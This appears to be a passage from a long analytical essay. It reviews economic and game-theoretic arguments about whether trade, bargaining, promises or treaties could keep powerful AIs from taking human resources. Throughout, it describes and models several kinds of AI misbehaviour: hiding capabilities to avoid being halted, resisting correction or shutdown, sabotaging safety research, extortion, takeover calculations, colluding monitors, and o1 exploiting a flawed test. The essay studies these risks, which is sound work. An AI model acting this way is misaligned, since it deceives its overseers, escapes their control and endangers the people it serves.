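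Unlike Alice, though, an AI can copy itself. If Alice could run a copy of herself for $100 an hour, the copy would finish the tax return for $50, and Betty would have to charge less than that. Salib and Goldstein recognise that AIs won't be short of time as Alice is, but they expect a shortage of something else, such as chips or energy, to keep the cost of running another copy high.

Much depends on whether the AI is short of chips or energy. People don't need advanced chips to live, so an AI that was short of chips could save some by hiring people. But people do need energy, and Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI short of it would do better to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. They suggest that a very capable AI might end an energy shortage by building fusion reactors. But it might also end a chip shortage by building more factories, and then it would have less reason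 to hire anyone.

Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living wage either. If a person's work is worth $5 a day to an AI, both can gain from a wage of $4, but the person can't live on that if food and shelter cost $20 a day. Filan raised this problem and added that explaining a job to a person might take a very advanced AI more effort than doing it. Salib agreed that both could happen, and that wages could fall almost to zero if there were too many workers.

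People could still work for each other. Salib and Goldstein expect this human economy to survive alongside trade with AIs, and cheap AI inventions could make it much richer. But the human economy would need farmland and power stations, and an AI might have other uses for those.

### Sunlight, horses and ants

Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, argues that an AI that doesn't care about people could refuse to give up even a tiny share of its resources to spare them. He was responding to the claim that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Earth receives about 0.000000045% of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose that share of its energy by leaving a gap for Earth. Yudkowsky compares this to Bernard Arnault, who doesn't give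 every stranger $77, even though that is about the same share of his $170 billion fortune.

People might offer to buy the sunlight, but they would have to use it to make something the AI valued more than what the AI could make with the same light. Yudkowsky compares this to selling Arnault a biscuit for $77. Even if the biscuit is worth that much to him, he won't pay $77 if he can get one for less elsewhere.

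Yudkowsky accepts the theory of comparative advantage and works through an example. Two countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia is faster at making both. Without trade, Freedonia needs 26 hours of work and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps them for hot dogs, Freedonia needs only 25 hours and Sylvania only 45.

Both countries gain from trade, but Freedonia saves only one hour. If it could take Sylvania's land with little effort and save two hours, it would gain more from conquest than from trade. The theory doesn't rule this out, because it compares trading with producing alone and assumes that both countries keep what they have.

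Salib gave Filan an example of a strong country that chooses trade. The United States could seize Guatemala's natural resources without much military difficulty, but an invasion would cost something and Guatemalans are happy to sell their coffee. This probably explains part of America's restraint. However, many Americans would also think such an invasion was wrong, so we can't infer from the example what a country without those scruples would do.

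Yudkowsky's other example is the horse, which Hanson used too. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but they were sent to the glue factory when that work was worth less than their hay. Hanson's answer is that people can live on their savings. That doesn't help Salib and Goldstein much, because people can keep their savings only if AIs respect human property, and Salib and Goldstein wanted trade to give AIs a reason to do so. If people's work is no longer worth its cost, AIs would need some other reason.

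People also don't trade with ants, although ants could do useful jobs such as cleaning inside narrow pipes. One reason is that ants can't understand an offer or keep a promise. People can do both, so an AI could make deals with us. This is a good reason to doubt the comparison between ants and people, but for a deal to be worthwhile, the AI would still have to gain more from it than from doing the work itself and using our land for something else.

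The small amount of energy people need can also be a reason for hope. Yudkowsky notes that human bodies run on about 100 watts each, so 800 gigawatts, a fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth, would be enough for everyone. An AI that cared about people even slightly might gladly leave them that much. But people would then survive because the AI was slightly aligned, and trade would have little to do with it.

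An AI that didn't care about people at all might still leave them some sunlight if they could do more damage than the sunlight was worth. Arnault might give $77 to someone who could easily break a $1,000 window if he refused. Salib and Goldstein rely partly on threats like this, since they think the AIs they have in mind would lose a lot in a war. But their argument leaves out the most capable systems, and an AI that can enclose the Sun is presumably one of them. The horse example is harder for them to exclude, because a person's work could be worth less than their food long before AIs are that powerful.

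## What happens to the bargain as the AI's outside options grow?

A peaceful trading relationship can end because one side finds something better, even if nobody cheats and both sides work as well as ever. An agent's outside option is the best it can get by leaving a deal, and the participation constraint requires the deal to be at least as good. In Salib and Goldstein's games, the AI's alternative to trade was an attack with a fixed payoff, but in practice its alternatives would probably improve as it learned to do without people.

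### Agreements that either side can leave

Economists have studied this problem in employment. Thomas and Worrall (1988), in *Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts*, consider a firm and a worker who can both walk away from their contract at no cost. The worker dislikes risk and the firm doesn't mind it, so both can gain if the firm pays a steady wage while the market wage moves up and down. But the firm will be tempted to hire someone cheaper when the market wage falls, and the worker will be tempted to leave when it rises.

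In the best contract that neither side would want to break, each market wage has a range around it, and the contract wage changes only when it falls outside the current range. It then moves by the smallest amount that brings it back in. If the worker earns $20 an hour and the range is $18 to $25, the wage stays at $20. If better offers elsewhere then raise the range to between $23 and $30, the wage rises to $23. The later survey *Limited Commitment Models of the Labor Market* (Thomas and Worrall, 2007) also allows for cases where no terms satisfy both sides and the relationship ends.

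If an AI is in the worker's place and its outside option keeps improving, people will have to keep making concessions, each just large enough to stop it leaving. Eventually there may be no concession that both sides prefer to a break. We therefore couldn't tell from a long peace with small concessions how close a break was.

Kocherlakota (1993), in *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment*, asks when two people with unsteady incomes will help each other if nobody can make them. The richer one will share only if

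u(c) + value of future sharing ≥ u(y) + value of a future alone

where y is today's income, c is what is left after the gift, and u turns income into satisfaction. In his example, one of the two gets $1 each period and the other gets nothing, with equal chances. Satisfaction is the square root of income and the discount factor, β, is 0.5. Equal sharing for ever is worth about 1.41 to the lucky one, while keeping the dollar and never sharing again is worth 1.5. So equal sharing breaks down. A smaller gift of 36 cents would survive, and equal sharing would work if β were above about 0.59.

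In Kocherlakota's setting, the rich person gives because anyone who is rich now will at some point be poor again and need help. An AI that expects to need people less every year isn't in this position. Patience makes the arrangement easier to sustain, but it doesn't give an AI a reason to give in return for help it never expects to need.

An AI might still need human help after a disaster. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model families of AI systems that share weights and infrastructure, so that one failure can hit all of them. In the model, people then restore the systems that have been useful to them. Being useful takes resources an AI could have used to copy itself, but it insures the AI against such failures. This insurance loses its value if people can't tell which systems deserve restoring, or if the AIs learn to restore themselves. It can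 also lose value without any new technology, because a growing AI population has to share a limited amount of human help. Even if some helpful behaviour survives, it may be too little to keep the human population from shrinking.

### What an indifferent AI would leave us

Mohseni models the AI's outside option explicitly. People get a share x of one unit of resources, such as land, energy and materials, and the AI gets the rest. The AI's capability, κ, is how much it can achieve per unit of resources, and its independence, θ, is the fraction of its output it could still produce without any human contribution.

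Say κ is 100 and θ is 0.97. With all the resources and no human help, the AI produces 97. If it leaves people a share x large enough to keep their work going, it produces 100 × (1 − x).

The human payoff from a share x of resources is 1 − e^(−sx), where s is how productive resources are when people control them. Before AI, people had all the resources and s was 1, so their payoff was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.632. If AI technology raises s to 20, people reach the same payoff when 20x = 1. So x_h, the share they need to be as well off as before AI, is 0.05.

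An AI that leaves people this 5% keeps 95 units of output. It could produce 97 alone, so an AI that doesn't care about people won't leave them the 5%. But if people could destroy or deny it 3 units in a conflict, it would end up with only 94 by breaking with them, and would do better to leave them their share.

In general, the AI accepts a share x only if

κ(1 − x) > κθ − κγ

where γ is the cost of conflict for the AI, as a fraction of what it could produce. Dividing by κ gives x < 1 − θ + γ. People need at least x_h, so an AI that doesn't care about them will leave them as well off as before only if

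1 − θ + γ > x_h

The left-hand side contains people's two kinds of leverage: withholding their contribution (worth 1 − θ) and doing damage (worth γ).

| Capability (κ) | Cost of conflict (γ) | AI's output after a break | AI's output if people keep 5% | Most it would leave people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0 | 97 | 95 | 3% |
| 100 | 0.03 | 94 | 95 | 6% |
| 1000 | 0.003 | 967 | 950 | 3.3% |

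The AI's independence is 0.97 in every row. The deal in the second row also depends on people being able to keep working with less than 6% of resources. If they needed 8% to keep their farms, schools and factories running, the AI would rather give up the benefit of their work than leave them that much.

In the third row, the AI is ten times as capable. It now loses 30 units instead of 3 if people stop working with it, but it also gives up 50 units instead of 5 by leaving them 5% of resources. Both amounts grow in proportion to its capability, which is why κ cancels out of the dependence term. The damage people can do is still 3 units, which is now only 0.3% of what the AI could produce. The deal would hold only if they could do more than 20 units of damage.

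In this model, the bargain ends because the AI becomes less dependent on people or because its output outgrows their ability to damage it, not because of greater capability alone. An AI could become a million times more capable and still have to pay people well if it depended on them for a large enough part of its output. Mohseni assumes that both changes will happen as capability grows. That is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the mathematics, and new kinds of work that only people can do would slow the AI's move toward independence.

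The deal in the second row also leaves the AI with less than it would have if people didn't exist (95 rather than 97), so the AI has a continuing reason to look for ways to protect itself from the damage they could do. Mohseni doesn't count a relationship like this as mutualism.

The damage would also have to last. The model has a single period, but suppose the AI operates over many years and people could hurt it only once, after which it would produce 97 units a year instead of 95. If its discount factor is 0.95 a year, those 2 extra units a year are worth 40 units today, so people would need to be able to destroy 40% of a year's output to deter it.

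However, the bargain "fails" here only in the sense that people end up worse off than before AI. In the first row, the AI would still leave them up to 3% of resources, which gives them about 71% of their old payoff. That is a serious loss but far from extinction, so someone who only wants deterrence to keep people alive could accept a much lower threshold than x_h. At full independence, the AI gains nothing from leaving people a share, so even this share disappears and people keep only what they can defend.

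### How independent could an AI become?

An AI would need much more than intelligence to become fully independent of humans. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra describes a self-sufficient AI population that has the factories, mines, chip plants and robots to keep growing without human labour. If a plague killed everyone, these systems could run the power plants, repair what broke and keep expanding. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) considers this plausible within five to ten years.

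The bargain could fail earlier than that. If s = 20 and people can't threaten the AI, the bargain holds only while the AI depends on them for more than 5% of its output, so it would already have failed with an AI that still needed them for the last 4%. People might not notice, because an AI may have good reason to hide how capable it is, as Mohseni shows.

Some very unequal partners in nature have stayed together for a very long time, such as the cells of animals and plants and the mitochondria that supply them with energy. This seems to be a more hopeful precedent, but Mohseni answers that such partnerships last because the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way of doing what it had needed them for. Farm animals, whose reproduction humans control, are numerous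 and well fed, but few people would want to be in their position.

### Worse off than if they had never met

If 1 − θ + γ is greater than x_h, there is a deal that leaves people as well off as before AI, but they may not get it. Bargaining guarantees each side only its disagreement point, which is what it ends up with if the talks fail. When a shopkeeper pays a gang not to burn down the shop, the agreement is peaceful and both sides prefer it to a fight, but the shopkeeper is worse off than if the gang had never come to town.

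Mohseni sets the human disagreement point, the payoff people get if bargaining fails, at (1 − δ) × 0.632, where 0.632 is their old payoff and δ is the fraction of it they lose. For the agreement, Mohseni uses a standard formula called the asymmetric Nash bargaining solution. The solution is the split that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over their disagreement points, weighted by bargaining power, which here means advantages like patience and speed.

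Suppose that s is still 20, that people would lose half their old payoff in a breakdown, and that the AI can produce nothing without them. If both sides have equal bargaining power, people get about 16% of resources, which is more than three times what they need. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power and human work can continue on 1% of resources, people get about 1.9% and are half as well off as they were before AI. So people can do badly even when the AI can't produce anything without them.

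In Mohseni's simulations, which cover about 16,000 combinations of parameters, a deal that benefited both sides was possible without any alignment in 62% of cases, but the two sides reached one in only 37%. These percentages depend on which combinations he tried, so they aren't probabilities. He also follows one imagined path on which capability, independence, bargaining power and the human cost of conflict all increase together. On that path, people fall below their old standard when the AI is about 34% independent, although a good deal remains possible until it is about 67% independent.

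Competition among AIs would increase the share of resources that people receive. If several AIs want the same people as partners, they will outbid each other until the winner gains nothing from the partnership. But none of them will offer more than 1 − θ, the most that human cooperation is worth to any of them. At 97% independence (θ = 0.97), people get at most 3% of resources, however many AIs bid. If the AIs are copies of one model and act together, they may not bid against each other at all.

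A commenter on Barnett (2024), *Consider granting AIs freedom*, a post in favour of AI rights, objected that a "negotiated solution" with AIs could be extortion. Barnett had appealed to the theory that rational agents fight only when bargaining fails, since both sides would avoid the losses of a war by agreeing on its likely result. The commenter replied that an AI might offer not to release a pandemic if people doubled its wealth, and after they paid, it or another AI could make the same offer again. The commenter expected the terms to get worse as the AIs had less to lose from war and people had less to offer, until people were choosing between a painless death and a painful one.

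Barnett replied that extortion still wouldn't leave people worse off than if AI had never existed, because AIs would create so much new wealth. That may be right, but bargaining can't guarantee it. New wealth raises what people could receive in a good deal, but they can still be made to accept as little as their disagreement point, which is what they would have if no deal were reached.

### Who controls the bottleneck?

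So far we have treated people as a single party in the bargain, but an AI would depend on some of them much more than on others. Suppose it needs a chemical for making chips, and either of two countries can supply it. Each country had a living standard of 100 before AI and would be at 40 without a deal. If one asks for terms that would bring it to 90, the other can win the contract by asking for 80, and they will undercut each other until both are at 40. This would happen even if the AI could not exist without the chemical.

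Dependence gives a supplier leverage only if the AI can't replace them. Mohseni proves this for any number of identical suppliers above one. A sole supplier has leverage, as does a group of suppliers that set their terms together, but most individual workers and most countries are in neither position.

In one of his examples, 5% of the population controls the AI's computing supply. This group stays above its old living standard until the AI is 92% independent, even if the AI doesn't care about anyone. The other 95% already need the AI to care about them a great deal when it is only half independent. The gap comes entirely from the assumption that the majority has less bargaining power and more to lose in a conflict, though both seem likely for people who don't control anything the AI needs.

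Governing AI through control of chips and data centres might preserve human leverage for a long time, but the leverage would belong to the governments and companies that had the control. Everyone else would have to hope it was used on their behalf. The same is true if AI remains a tool with no goals of its own. The second party to the bargain is then the tool's owner, and α measures how much the owner cares about other people.

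Economists also use "bottleneck" for work that an economy must do more of to keep growing, such as producing energy. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, argues that once computers can do every kind of work and computing power keeps growing, AI will eventually do all the bottleneck work. Comparative advantage doesn't prevent this. If only people did one essential job while AI did the rest, that job would limit growth as the output of everything else increased, so using computers for it too would become worthwhile.

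People could still earn wages but, like Betty competing with copies of Alice, they could earn no more than it would cost to replace them with computers. As the rest of the economy grows, labour's share of income falls towards zero. Even so, Restrepo finds that average wages would be higher than before such AI existed.

This result is compatible with Mohseni's, though the two seem to conflict. When human work simply adds to what computers produce, labour's share of income is roughly 1 − θ. A share near zero ends the bargain only if it is smaller than x_h, which could also be close to zero in a very rich economy. If people added 0.1% to output and could live as well as before on 0.05% of resources, both sides could still gain. Restrepo's model gives good reason not to treat a collapsing labour share as proof that people will be poor. However, it assumes a competitive market in which everyone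 keeps what they own, and its only inputs are labour and computing power (which can include energy), so it leaves out the possibility that AIs outbid people for farmland or take it.

### How much would the AI have to care?

If an AI is fully independent and people can't hurt it, they will stay as well off as before only if it cares about them. Mohseni gives the AI a payoff of

(1 − α) × its own output + α × the human payoff

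where α is its alignment. Leaving people the share x_h costs the AI κx_h of output and gives people a payoff of 0.632. The AI will prefer this to leaving them nothing only if α × 0.632 is greater than (1 − α) × κx_h, which means that

α > κx_h / (κx_h + 0.632)

This lower bound holds however the two sides bargain. If the AI has all the bargaining power, it will choose the share it likes best, and the requirement is somewhat higher. With x_h = 0.05, the figures are:

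| Capability (κ) | Minimum alignment under any bargain | Alignment needed if the AI has all the bargaining power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 1000 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

An AI's alignment number depends on the units used to measure its output, so an alignment of 0.99 doesn't mean that the AI is 99% good or behaves well 99% of the time. If we counted output in thousands, the AI in the last row would have a capability of 1 and a minimum alignment of 0.07, with no change in its behaviour. In any units, the AI in the last row gives up a thousand times as much output for people as the one in the first row, so it has to value their welfare a thousand times as highly relative to a unit of its own output.

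The AI also has to care about human welfare itself, but training may make it care instead about a measure that only partly tracks welfare, such as reported satisfaction. In Mohseni's model, if the measure picks up only a tenth of any change in human welfare, an AI with an alignment of 0.9 towards that measure bargains like one with an alignment of 0.47.

### Must an AI want everything?

The claim that alignment has to become almost perfect depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals. Under this premise, as an AI becomes more capable, the value to it of an extra unit of resources grows without limit relative to that unit's value to people at their old living standard. This would fit Salib and Goldstein's prime-number AI but not an AI that wants to keep a single museum open.

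Mohseni ran his simulations with and without the premise. With it, 42% of cases required alignment between 0.9 and 0.9999, but without it, none required more than 0.9. Removing the premise lowered the median requirement from 0.98 to 0.51 among cases where the AI was very independent and powerful. So people who think AIs will have modest goals can reject the near-perfect standard, but most of these cases still required some alignment.

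Yudkowsky expects AIs to have insatiable goals partly for commercial reasons. He argues that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another one. Companies want AIs that solve hard problems, and training on hard problems rewards persistence. His example is OpenAI's o1 model, which had to break into a piece of software during a 2024 security test, but a bug had kept the software from starting. The model found a flaw in the test system, started the software itself and made it print the answer.

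This is good evidence that training can produce persistence, but weaker evidence that it can produce insatiability, because a model can try very hard to finish a task and then stop. Yudkowsky adds that an AI's goals may have many parts, and that it would want more energy if even one of them were open-ended. He also says that even a lazy AI might build a successor that isn't lazy. The first point seems stronger, since developers don't choose an AI's goals one by one and would have to get every part right. But neither point shows how strongly an AI would want the last few per cent of resources.

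Economic growth could also reduce the resources needed to support people. If human productivity rises as fast as AI capability, x_h falls as fast as κ rises and the required alignment stops increasing. An AI with κ = 1000 in a world where s = 20,000 needs an alignment of only 0.07 under the lower bound, the same as in the first row of the table. This is the most promising way to avoid needing near-perfect alignment. It might not be enough, because technology can reduce the land and energy needed to feed a person only up to a point. It also wouldn't help with an AI whose alignment is zero, which would refuse to give even a tiny gift, as in Yudkowsky's comparison with Arnault.

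An AI with modest goals might have no use for the resources people live on, in which case it would lose nothing by keeping people around. Mohseni agrees that people who only want to consume would be fairly safe with such an AI. But people may also want to be able to correct it, and even an AI with a modest goal, such as keeping a museum open, has a reason to resist anyone who might stop it. If people put a weight of 0.2 on control and would use full control to correct the AI half the time, he finds that the AI needs an alignment of about 0.71 to accept this. If they would correct it 90% of the time, it needs about 0.82. More effective oversight therefore requires a more aligned AI, unless people can impose it by force.

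The last possibility is that a powerful AI leaves people alone. In his comments on AI rights, Barnett argues that as people become less important, harming them gets easier but also less useful. Hunter-gatherers almost never stand in the way of anyone's plans today, so hardly anyone has a reason to fight them. They would be a serious obstacle if they ran the world's major governments.

In deterrence terms, Barnett's point is that the gain from violation, B, might shrink along with the penalty. Part of it probably would, because an AI that people can't switch off has no need to attack them in self-defence. But the land under a city would be just as useful to an AI if the inhabitants were harmless. Barnett raises the comparison with wild animals, which people often kill by clearing forests even when the animals pose no threat, but he doubts that AIs would treat people this way.

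Mohseni accepts that if an AI can get everything it wants without touching what people have, δ is zero and people keep their old standard of living, losing only the benefits of trade. But the AI could raise δ above zero without starting a war, by buying land, power and metals on the open market at prices people can't match. It would have broken no law, so a court couldn't punish it.

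## Can a promise made today bind an AI that will be stronger tomorrow?

While an AI still needs people, they could let it become more capable in exchange for a promise to leave them enough land, energy and metal to live well. But the AI would have to keep this promise later, when it would lose little by breaking it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and they have studied it mostly in wars between states.

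### Afraid of the coming peace

War destroys things that both sides want, so both would nearly always be better off with some settlement than with fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational leaders sometimes fail to agree on one. One of his answers is that nobody can make a state keep its word after it has grown stronger.

Suppose people and an AI share 100 units of resources in each of two periods. If they fight in the first period, the winner gets all the resources from both periods, minus the 10% that the war destroys. People have an 80% chance of winning now. By the second period, the AI will have grown stronger and will have an 80% chance of winning.

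If people fight now, they can expect 144 units over the two periods (0.8 × 90 = 72 in each), and the AI can expect 36. If they wait, the AI could expect 72 units from a war in the second period, so it will accept nothing less, and people will get at most 28 in that period. Even if the AI hands over all 100 units in the first period, people end up with at most 128, which is less than the 144 they can expect from fighting now.

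Both sides lose when the AI can't make a binding promise. If it could bind itself to giving people 75 units in each period, people would have 150 instead of 144, and the AI would have 50 instead of 36. But in the second period the AI would be keeping 25 units when it could get 72 by fighting, so people have no reason to believe the promise.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the general condition. The declining side fights if

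W > R + β(R′ − A′)

where W is what it can expect from fighting now, R is everything there is to share today, R′ is everything there will be to share later, A′ is what the rising side could then win by fighting, and β is the discount factor. With β at 1, the example gives 144 > 100 + (100 − 72). The AI's chance of winning could rise from 20% to about 62% before peace became impossible. A more destructive war would also help. If it destroyed half of everything, people could expect only 80 units from fighting, and the AI could buy peace by giving up most of the first period's resources.

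Fearon points out that a declining state in this position fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not a future attack. So people could have reason to act against an AI even if they were sure it would never start a war, because it might buy up their land.

Wars of this kind require a large, fast change in power. Powell describes another of Fearon's models, in which each concession makes the rising side a little stronger. As long as power changes smoothly, the two sides never fight, because the rising side always asks for as much as it can without making war worthwhile for the other side. Slower AI progress might therefore remove the reason for a war without doing much to protect what people have.

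### Would people and AIs go to war?

Goldstein's *Will AI and humanity go to war?* (*AI & Society*, 2026) applies this theory to AIs that are about as powerful as people and have conflicting goals. It leaves out much stronger AIs, which would lose almost nothing in a war.

He expects commitments to fail because AI capabilities keep growing, sometimes in sudden jumps, and because AIs can help build better AIs. Some of the most likely disputes are also about power itself, which makes a stable compromise hard to find. If people allow an AI to improve itself a little, it can use the added strength to reopen the bargain. An AI that accepts an off-switch likewise weakens its position in later bargaining.

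Even if power stayed the same, the two sides might disagree about who would win. Suppose people think they have an 80% chance and the AI thinks it has a 40% chance. If a war destroys 10% of 100 units, people will want at least 72 and the AI at least 36, which is more than the 100 available. Fearon describes how, in 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan couldn't correct the mistake because the Russians had no reason to believe its claims about its army, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

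People and AIs have never fought a war, so there is no record to judge the odds by, and Goldstein notes that nobody knows how to turn an AI's test scores into a chance of victory. Biological weapons, for example, may be useless against an AI. He expects the two sides to disagree about the odds, because they may reason differently and because many people will assume that AIs will always be docile. That disagreement could prevent a deal. Uncertainty alone wouldn't, since both sides could be equally unsure and still settle on the same odds.

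He also thinks such a war would be hard to limit. States spare each other's civilians partly because they have civilians of their own, but an AI may have none, and its data centres may be inside human cities. He suggests giving AIs a territory, perhaps Antarctica, so that a conflict could be about its borders. He also recommends better tests of what AIs can do and a cap on how fast their capabilities grow.

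The cap seems more important than the tests. Better tests would help the two sides agree on the odds, but they could also make it obvious that the AI will soon be stronger, which would give the other side a reason to strike first.

### Stopping in time

People can stop AI development before power shifts, which would do them less harm than war. In a two-period model by Mohseni, they can halt after the first period and keep that period's terms, and they do so whenever they expect the next agreement to leave them worse off. If the AI could commit in advance to a later share, people would halt only when no share could make one side better off without hurting the other.

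In one of his examples, an AI with an alignment of 0.8 becomes 50 times as capable between the two periods. At first it leaves people all the resources, which gives them a payoff of 0.95. Later, better technology would give them the same payoff from 30% of the resources, so the AI could use the other 70% without making them worse off. But if the AI no longer needs people and has all the bargaining power, their payoff will be only about 0.13. So people halt, and neither side benefits from the better technology.

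This problem can get worse when the AI cares more about people. When the AI didn't care about people at all, they halted in 65% of the combinations of independence and bargaining power that Mohseni tried, even though this left both sides worse off. When its alignment was 0.8, they did so in 86%. A more caring AI gives people better terms today, so they have more to lose. The problem disappears only when alignment is above about 0.995.

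In the model, people act together, know what the later terms will be, and can keep today's terms by halting AI development. Any of these assumptions may fail. For example, if two countries are developing AI and one halts, the other may continue, leaving the first with worse terms anyway.

### Why a capable AI might hide it

People also have to notice in time that an AI is becoming too capable. In another of Mohseni's models, they test an AI and then decide whether to continue with it. Suppose they gain 1 from continuing with a weak AI. With a highly capable one, they would gain 5 if it were aligned and lose 10 if it weren't, and they think the two are equally likely. On average, they would lose 2.5 by continuing with a capable AI, so they will halt any AI they know to be capable.

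Suppose the AI values continuing at 100, hiding its abilities reduces that value by 10, and the test catches hidden abilities half the time. Hiding is worth 50 − 10 = 40 to the AI, while an honest result is worth nothing. An aligned AI has at least as much reason to hide, because people can't tell it apart from a misaligned one and would halt both. If they catch an AI hiding its abilities, they learn nothing about whether it is aligned.

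This works only if highly capable AIs are rare enough for people to keep trusting low scores. In the example, they must make up less than about 44% of all AIs. If they were more common, people would no longer want to continue with every AI that looked weak.

The result also depends on assuming that an aligned AI cares about human welfare but also wants to keep running and doesn't much mind deceiving people. An AI that was willing to be stopped, or that hated lying, wouldn't hide its capabilities. Mohseni cites experiments in which researchers got language models to deliberately do badly on capability tests. These are evidence that models can hide what they can do, but not that they would do it to avoid a halt.

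Mohseni recommends against deciding whether to halt an AI based on its capability alone, because that gives every capable AI a reason to hide its abilities. People could also pay AIs to be honest about their abilities. In the example, a misaligned AI would reveal its abilities for any payment above 40, even if people then halted it.

### Paying AIs that cooperate early

*Making deals with early schemers* describes a scenario in which a company in March 2028 has a misaligned AI that is too weak to seize power, so it mostly does its job while quietly sabotaging safety research. In December the company deploys a more capable successor, which eventually takes over. The post argues that a deal with the earlier AI could have prevented this. The AI would admit that it was misaligned, stop the sabotage and report any security holes it knew about. In exchange, the company would give money to a foundation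 whose trustees represented the AI's interests. Most of the money would stay invested until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its word.

A deal with an AI that will soon be obsolete avoids much of the commitment problem, because the AI that makes the promise isn't the one that becomes powerful. Its successors may not share its goals. The AI loses the money held back if it cheats, and it will probably be paid only if people stay in control, so it has a reason to help them against later AIs. A successor might reward it for staying silent, but the successor doesn't exist yet and can't make it an offer.

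The share of the future an AI would want in a deal depends on how strong it is and how far it trusts people. Suppose an AI wants as large a share as possible. If it has a 1% chance of getting everything without a deal and thinks there is a 50% chance that people will keep their promise, it will want more than 1% ÷ 0.5, or 2% of the future. An AI with a 40% chance would want more than 80%, and one with a 60% chance would refuse even if people offered it everything. A risk-averse AI would accept less.

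There may not be much time to make such deals. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* describes a company that controls its AI too well to need a deal and then, after one jump in capability, can't buy the AI off even with $100 billion. The post recommends deals that both sides can complete and check soon. For example, an AI could show how its copies had sabotaged past research, and people could verify this straight away. Checking that an AI has given up on seizing power is much harder. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* would limit the AI's promise to a fixed term, such as 2026 to 2028, and pay the AI later if people could verify that it had behaved and would spend the money acceptably.

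*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers a more ambitious deal, in which people let a young AI grow into a superintelligence and it promises them a large part of the universe's resources. The page argues against this deal, partly because the AI probably wouldn't value keeping promises for its own sake. The objection is strong here, since people could hold no stake large enough to make a superintelligence keep its promise, but it is weaker against paying an AI that will never become so powerful.

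### Who would enforce a treaty?

If a promise has to bind an AI after it becomes stronger than people, something other than people has to enforce it. Mohseni recommends building this enforcement mechanism while people can still halt development, because later the AI would have more influence over its terms. The mechanism would also have to keep working against an AI that may be able to find ways around it.

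Two parties, which could be countries, could jointly build an AI agent to enforce their treaty. *Law-Following AI 3* describes two leading nations that agree not to race to build AI that can do most human work, and to share the profits instead. It argues that such agreements are harder to rely on if AI agents are willing to break the law. If neither country's agents would help it cheat, a leader who wanted to break the treaty would have to do so without their help.

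A treaty agent could instead punish the stronger party, perhaps by switching off some of its computers. If the agent controlled a fixed fraction of the AI's computers, the punishment it could threaten could grow with the AI, unlike a fixed amount of damage. In the earlier example where people need 5% of resources, control of a tenth of the AI's computing might be enough, even if the AI no longer needed people. But the AI would then have good reason to build new computers where the agent couldn't reach them.

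The agent would also have to want to enforce the treaty. Mohseni argues that an AI enforcer protects people with no leverage left only if it cares about them, and that a limit built into the stronger AI itself is a form of alignment. The idea could still be useful, because building one agent that reliably enforces a short treaty may be easier than giving every powerful AI good values. But the treaty would then depend on that agent's alignment instead of replacing it.

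Using many enforcers is also risky if they come from the AIs they are meant to watch. Mohseni assumes that AIs that keep more resources spread faster. Suppose honest AIs leave people 5% of their resources and cheats leave them nothing. If monitors catch 20% of cheats and take half of each one's resources, a cheat loses 10% on average, more than an honest AI gives up, so cheating dies out. But if the monitors come from the same population and the cheats among them don't report other cheats, the average loss falls as cheating spreads. When more than half of the AIs cheat, the loss is below 5%, and cheating takes over. So Mohseni recommends choosing monitors from outside the population.

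### Why should an AI believe people?

A deal also fails if the AI doesn't trust the people offering it. An early AI that reveals its sabotage gives up its bargaining power immediately and gets most of its payment much later. In this deal the AI is the side that becomes weaker, so people may be tempted to keep the money.

The AI may not even know whether the offer is real. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* describes AIs as very vulnerable when they try to work out what is true, because people have so much control over them. Researchers already try to teach models invented facts, as *Making deals with early schemers* notes, and by default a model forgets a negotiation while people keep what they learned from it. The post recommends building a record of kept promises, including immediate payments where an AI can show better behaviour right away. With a foundation, the AI would mainly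 have to trust the trustees instead of the company. But AIs aren't legal persons and can't sue, so binding the trustees by law might be difficult.

People can also promise more than they have the power to give. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* points out that nobody alive can commit the resources of the far future, and that a small research group can't promise things that only an AI's developer controls. A commenter on the post added that governments would strongly disapprove of private individuals negotiating with AIs they knew to be misaligned.

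An AI would probably value a promise not to shut it down more than any other. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI that earns 1 unit per step, has a discount factor of 0.99 and faces a 1% chance of shutdown at each step. Cooperating is worth about 50 units. Taking over is worth 99 minus whatever the AI loses in the fight, so it will attack unless it would lose more than about 49. If the chance of shutdown were only 0.1% per step, cooperating would be worth about 91 units, and a loss of just over 8 would deter it. These figures assume that a takeover always succeeds, so a real AI would have more reason to hesitate.

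If people kept a promise never to shut down an AI, they would be unable to stop it if it was becoming too strong. They could instead promise to shut it down only if it failed certain tests. This would reduce the risk of shutdown for a well-behaved AI and still let people shut down one that failed, but it would also give a badly behaved AI a reason to cheat on the tests.

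## Would AIs protect human property to protect their own?

People may be unable to hold a stronger AI to its promises, but other AIs might do it for them. Guive Assadi, who works at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI labs, argues that AIs that own property would have a selfish reason to leave human property alone. If some AIs robbed people, the others would have to wonder whether they would be robbed next. Unlike Salib and Goldstein's argument, Assadi's doesn't require AIs to keep wanting human labour, because he allows for a future in which people do no work and live on what they own.

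### Property as a convention

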